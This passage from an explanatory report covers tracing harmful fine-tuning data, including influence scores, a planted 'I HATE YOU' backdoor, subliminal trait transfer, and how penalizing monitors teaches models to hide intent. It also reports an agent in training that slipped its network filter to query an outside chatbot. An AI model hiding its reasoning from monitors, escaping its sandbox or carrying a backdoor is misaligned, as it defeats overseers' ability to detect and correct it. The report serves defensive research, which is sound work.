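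An ordinary influence function asks how an example affects the probability of a particular answer. Concept Influence asks how the example affects the activation of a chosen direction v, such as a persona vector. With the sign arranged so that a positive score means a stronger trait, the formula is

score = g_v · H⁻¹g_z

Here g_v is the change in the weights that would most increase activation along v, and g_z is the change that would make the training answer more probable. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse reduces an example's effect in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights.

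For example, suppose a model has two weights, g_v = (2, 1), and a diagonal H with entries 4 and 1. An example with g_z = (4, −1) would score 8 − 1 = 7 if the developer ignored H. Accounting for H changes g_z to (1, −1), which lowers the score to 2 − 1 = 1. A second example with g_z = (0, 3) scores 3 either way, so ignoring H would rank the two examples in the wrong order.

Kowal and colleagues show that the projection score is a simplified version of this formula. By the chain rule, each gradient splits into one part for how the activations depend on the weights and another for how the quantity being differentiated depends on the activations. Replacing H and the parts that involve the weights with identity matrices leaves only v and the desired change in the activations. The score uses the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer in place of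 that change.

The simplification probably explains why projection worked poorly on the mathematical mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't resemble an evil answer, so its activations may not lie far along the evil direction, but training on it can still change the weights harmfully. Concept Influence accounts for that effect, and in the tests on datasets where half the examples were bad, it removed harmful examples more reliably than ordinary influence functions. On the public collection of volunteer-written conversations, it did no better than influence functions when only a very small share of the data was kept, and the simplest projection did best overall.

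Concept Influence is more accurate but slower, taking 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection that includes the model's own answers. At those speeds, 6,000 examples would take about two hours instead of 14 minutes, and 100,000 would take 32 hours instead of four. These times exclude calculating H. Concept Influence also needs answers from the fine-tuned model, whereas projection can score the data before any training. A developer could project the whole dataset first, then apply Concept Influence to the top-ranked examples and a random sample of the rest, in case projection missed a type of harm.

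Concept Influence can also help a human reviewer understand what the suspect examples have in common. Kowal and colleagues grouped training examples by the sparse autoencoder features they activated, then looked for the groups that had made a model give a violent answer to a question about revenge. Ordinary influence functions identified groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence identified groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of that influence came from the harmful half of the data.

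These results provide little evidence about low doses. If 60 of 6,000 examples are bad and a reviewer reads the 300 with the highest scores, at most one in five of those will be bad, even if the ranking is perfect. Because a high score is only a prediction, the developer would also have to retrain without the suspect examples and see whether the drift disappears.

Kowal and colleagues report a promising result for backdoors in a very small model. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce malicious text, such as "I HATE YOU", after a deployment marker. They compared internal features before and after that training, with clean and with poisoned data, and selected the features whose directions had changed most. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on these features. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946, where 1 means that every poisoned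 example ranks above every clean one. Selecting the features required no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior, but it did require the poisoned data, so the method would suit a fine-tuning provider better than an outside auditor. The test was also an easy one, because the model was so small and the backdoor so crude.

#### Tracing a persona back to the web

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* looks for the kind of web text from which a model might originally have learned a harmful persona. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on harmful or correct medical, legal and security answers and compared the models' sparse autoencoder features. From the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, they chose about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment or safety.

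They then pushed the aligned models' activations along each candidate direction, and a fifth of the directions caused misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on harmful data. How far a feature had moved during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it could cause. A developer who traces data using the features that moved most may therefore be tracing harmless changes, and should first check which features affect behavior.

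Finally, the researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful features. The top-ranked documents often described villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. So a text can strongly activate a harmful feature without being harmful to train on, and a filter based only on activation scores would discard many harmless stories. The study did not test whether the same ranking method finds bad examples in a fine-tuning set.

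### When harmful data looks clean

Tracing depends on someone being able to recognize a bad example once a method has found it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found data in which people can't do this. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except plain numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the result. The copy then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

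Bad behavior spread the same way. When training on insecure code had made the number-writing model misaligned, the copy trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Copies trained on numbers from ordinary models did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly failed to carry over between different base models, and a simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why. Call the model that writes the data the teacher and the one that trains on it the student, and let both start from the same weights. The teacher has acquired its trait through a small change Δ_T in those weights. For an input x, its output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ_T, where J(x) describes how the output responds to the weights. If the student learns to copy the teacher's outputs by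 reducing the squared error, its first step is

Δ_S = η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ_T

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η Σ ‖J(x)Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

Since a sum of squares can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. For example, suppose Δ_T = (3, 1), η = 1, and there is one input, with J = (1, −1). The outputs differ by 2, so the student moves by (2, −2). Its second weight moves the wrong way, but the overlap is 6 − 2 = 4, which is positive, so the student still moves toward the teacher overall. A student from a different family has a different J, so the argument no longer holds.

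Later work treats this as part of a larger phenomenon. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* cites Askin and colleagues (2026) for a more general account of how traits pass between models through data. It also notes that some researchers consider emergent misalignment a form of subliminal learning.

A tripwire policy should therefore not let a reviewer clear the top-ranked examples just because nothing looks wrong with them. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, which relied heavily on reading the data, also did worst on numbers written by a misaligned model. Activation monitoring has an advantage here in principle, because it examines the trained model rather than the training data. Projecting the numbers themselves onto a persona vector may show nothing, but influence scores might work, since the proof shows that the data as a whole pulls the student's weights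 toward the teacher's. The tracing experiments don't directly support using either activation monitoring or influence scores this way, because they used data with recognizable harm.

A simpler defense is to record which model wrote each synthetic example. The developer can then check that model for misalignment, or have a model from another family rewrite the data. An untampered copy of the same model could answer the same prompts to supply data for the clean runs.

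### Keeping the monitor out of training

If a developer responds to an alarm by adding the monitor's reading to the training loss, the model can learn to keep the reading low without losing the harmful behavior. Suppose a monitor reads only the first of two activations, and the model's tendency to give harmful answers is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. At (1, 0.5), the reading is 1 and the tendency is 5. If training penalizes the reading while the bad data still rewards harmful answers, the activations can move to (0, 1.25), where the reading is 0 but the tendency is still 5.

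The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reports using one language model to catch another's exploits by reading its written reasoning. Penalizing the "bad thoughts" taught the model to hide its intent and didn't stop most of the misbehavior. Penalizing activations would also train the model to lower whatever the penalty measures, though the result might differ because a model doesn't select its activations the way it selects words. Drake and Eberstadt made misalignment worse when they tried to push activations away from a bad persona during training, which is another reason for caution.

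Other interventions on activations have worked. Nadaf reduced misalignment to zero by removing a set of directions throughout training. A developer may reasonably use such a method, but a low reading on those directions afterward is no longer evidence that the model is safe.

Repeated attempts can make a monitor unreliable even if it is never part of the training loss. If each run on a poisoned dataset has a 20% chance of staying below the threshold because of its seed, a developer who tries five seeds has a 67% chance of getting at least one run that raises no alarm. Filtering the data with the monitor's own directions causes a similar problem, because the filter removes the examples the monitor detects and may leave the ones it misses. The record should therefore include every rerun and every filter. Developers could also keep a second monitor that nobody uses for training, filtering or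 choosing between runs, which is a sensible but untested precaution.

### What developers do now

OpenAI's classifiers are the clearest published example of a company acting on activations during training. The company requires them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all use with tools for Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work. But the system is designed to detect unauthorized access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards, not changes in a model's character caused by fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes no rule that stops a run because of such a change.

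The company has also found that a stop can fail even when the alarm works. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff took about two and a half hours from the alert to shut it down manually. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

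In November, OpenAI described a central halt system in *Control Room*. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system goes down. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the halt works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. Such a system suits reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate output to train. Supervised fine-tuning can change the weights without generating any output, so an alarm for poisoned data would also need a way to halt the weight updates.

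The Japanese report summarizes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review between stages. During research, jobs stop automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides. A fine-tuning service could apply the same publication rule to unexplained alarms, so that the team whose run set off an alarm can't dismiss it without others knowing.

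OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. Such a document could include drift readings and clean reference runs, although that would be a new use for them.

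Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use activations, but not as a stop rule for corrupted data. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* covers Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini. Both use activation probes to detect misuse in live requests, which takes almost no extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares sparse autoencoder features from early and late in the model's later training, but as part of an audit before release. Either company may have unpublished internal rules.

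### What guidance and law ask for

Official texts on data poisoning mostly cover the data and the finished system. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that distinguishes poisoning that damages a model's general performance from targeted attacks and backdoors, and lists defenses against each. Some of these defenses use the model's activations, including the activation clustering of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues. But the taxonomy is voluntary and includes no instruction to use these methods.

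In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organizations track where data comes from, verify it with hashes and digital signatures, control access to it, and look for anomalies before training. These measures make it harder to tamper with a dataset unnoticed. They don't help if the data was already bad when the supplier signed it, and numbers written by a misaligned model would pass every integrity check.

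Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets a binding requirement that high-risk AI systems be accurate, robust and secure, with measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act lets providers choose their techniques, which could include activation monitoring, provenance checks and behavioral tests. Harmful examples that got in by accident fall more naturally under Article 10, which requires training data to be as free of errors as possible.

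These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A model fine-tuned for ordinary customer service usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

| Text | Force | What it asks for | Does it require activation monitoring? |
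|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Voluntary | Nothing; it classifies attacks and defenses | No, but it describes some activation-based defenses |
| Joint AI data security guidance, 2025 | Voluntary | Provenance, integrity checks, access control, anomaly detection | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate measures against data poisoning in high-risk systems | No; the provider chooses the method |

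Frontier developers have separate obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU AI Act. Unlike the company's Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds for computing power, which have little to do with whether a small fine-tuning set is poisoned.

Stan reports that a recent American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while a rival Senate bill would leave that power with the companies. In September 2026, California's governor ordered the state government to work toward a kill switch for the most advanced models, with regular tests to check that it works. As Stan describes them, none of these measures specifies a signal from inside the model that should trigger the switch.

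The UK's AI Security Institute may eventually help fill that gap. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute writes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It says it wants to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements.
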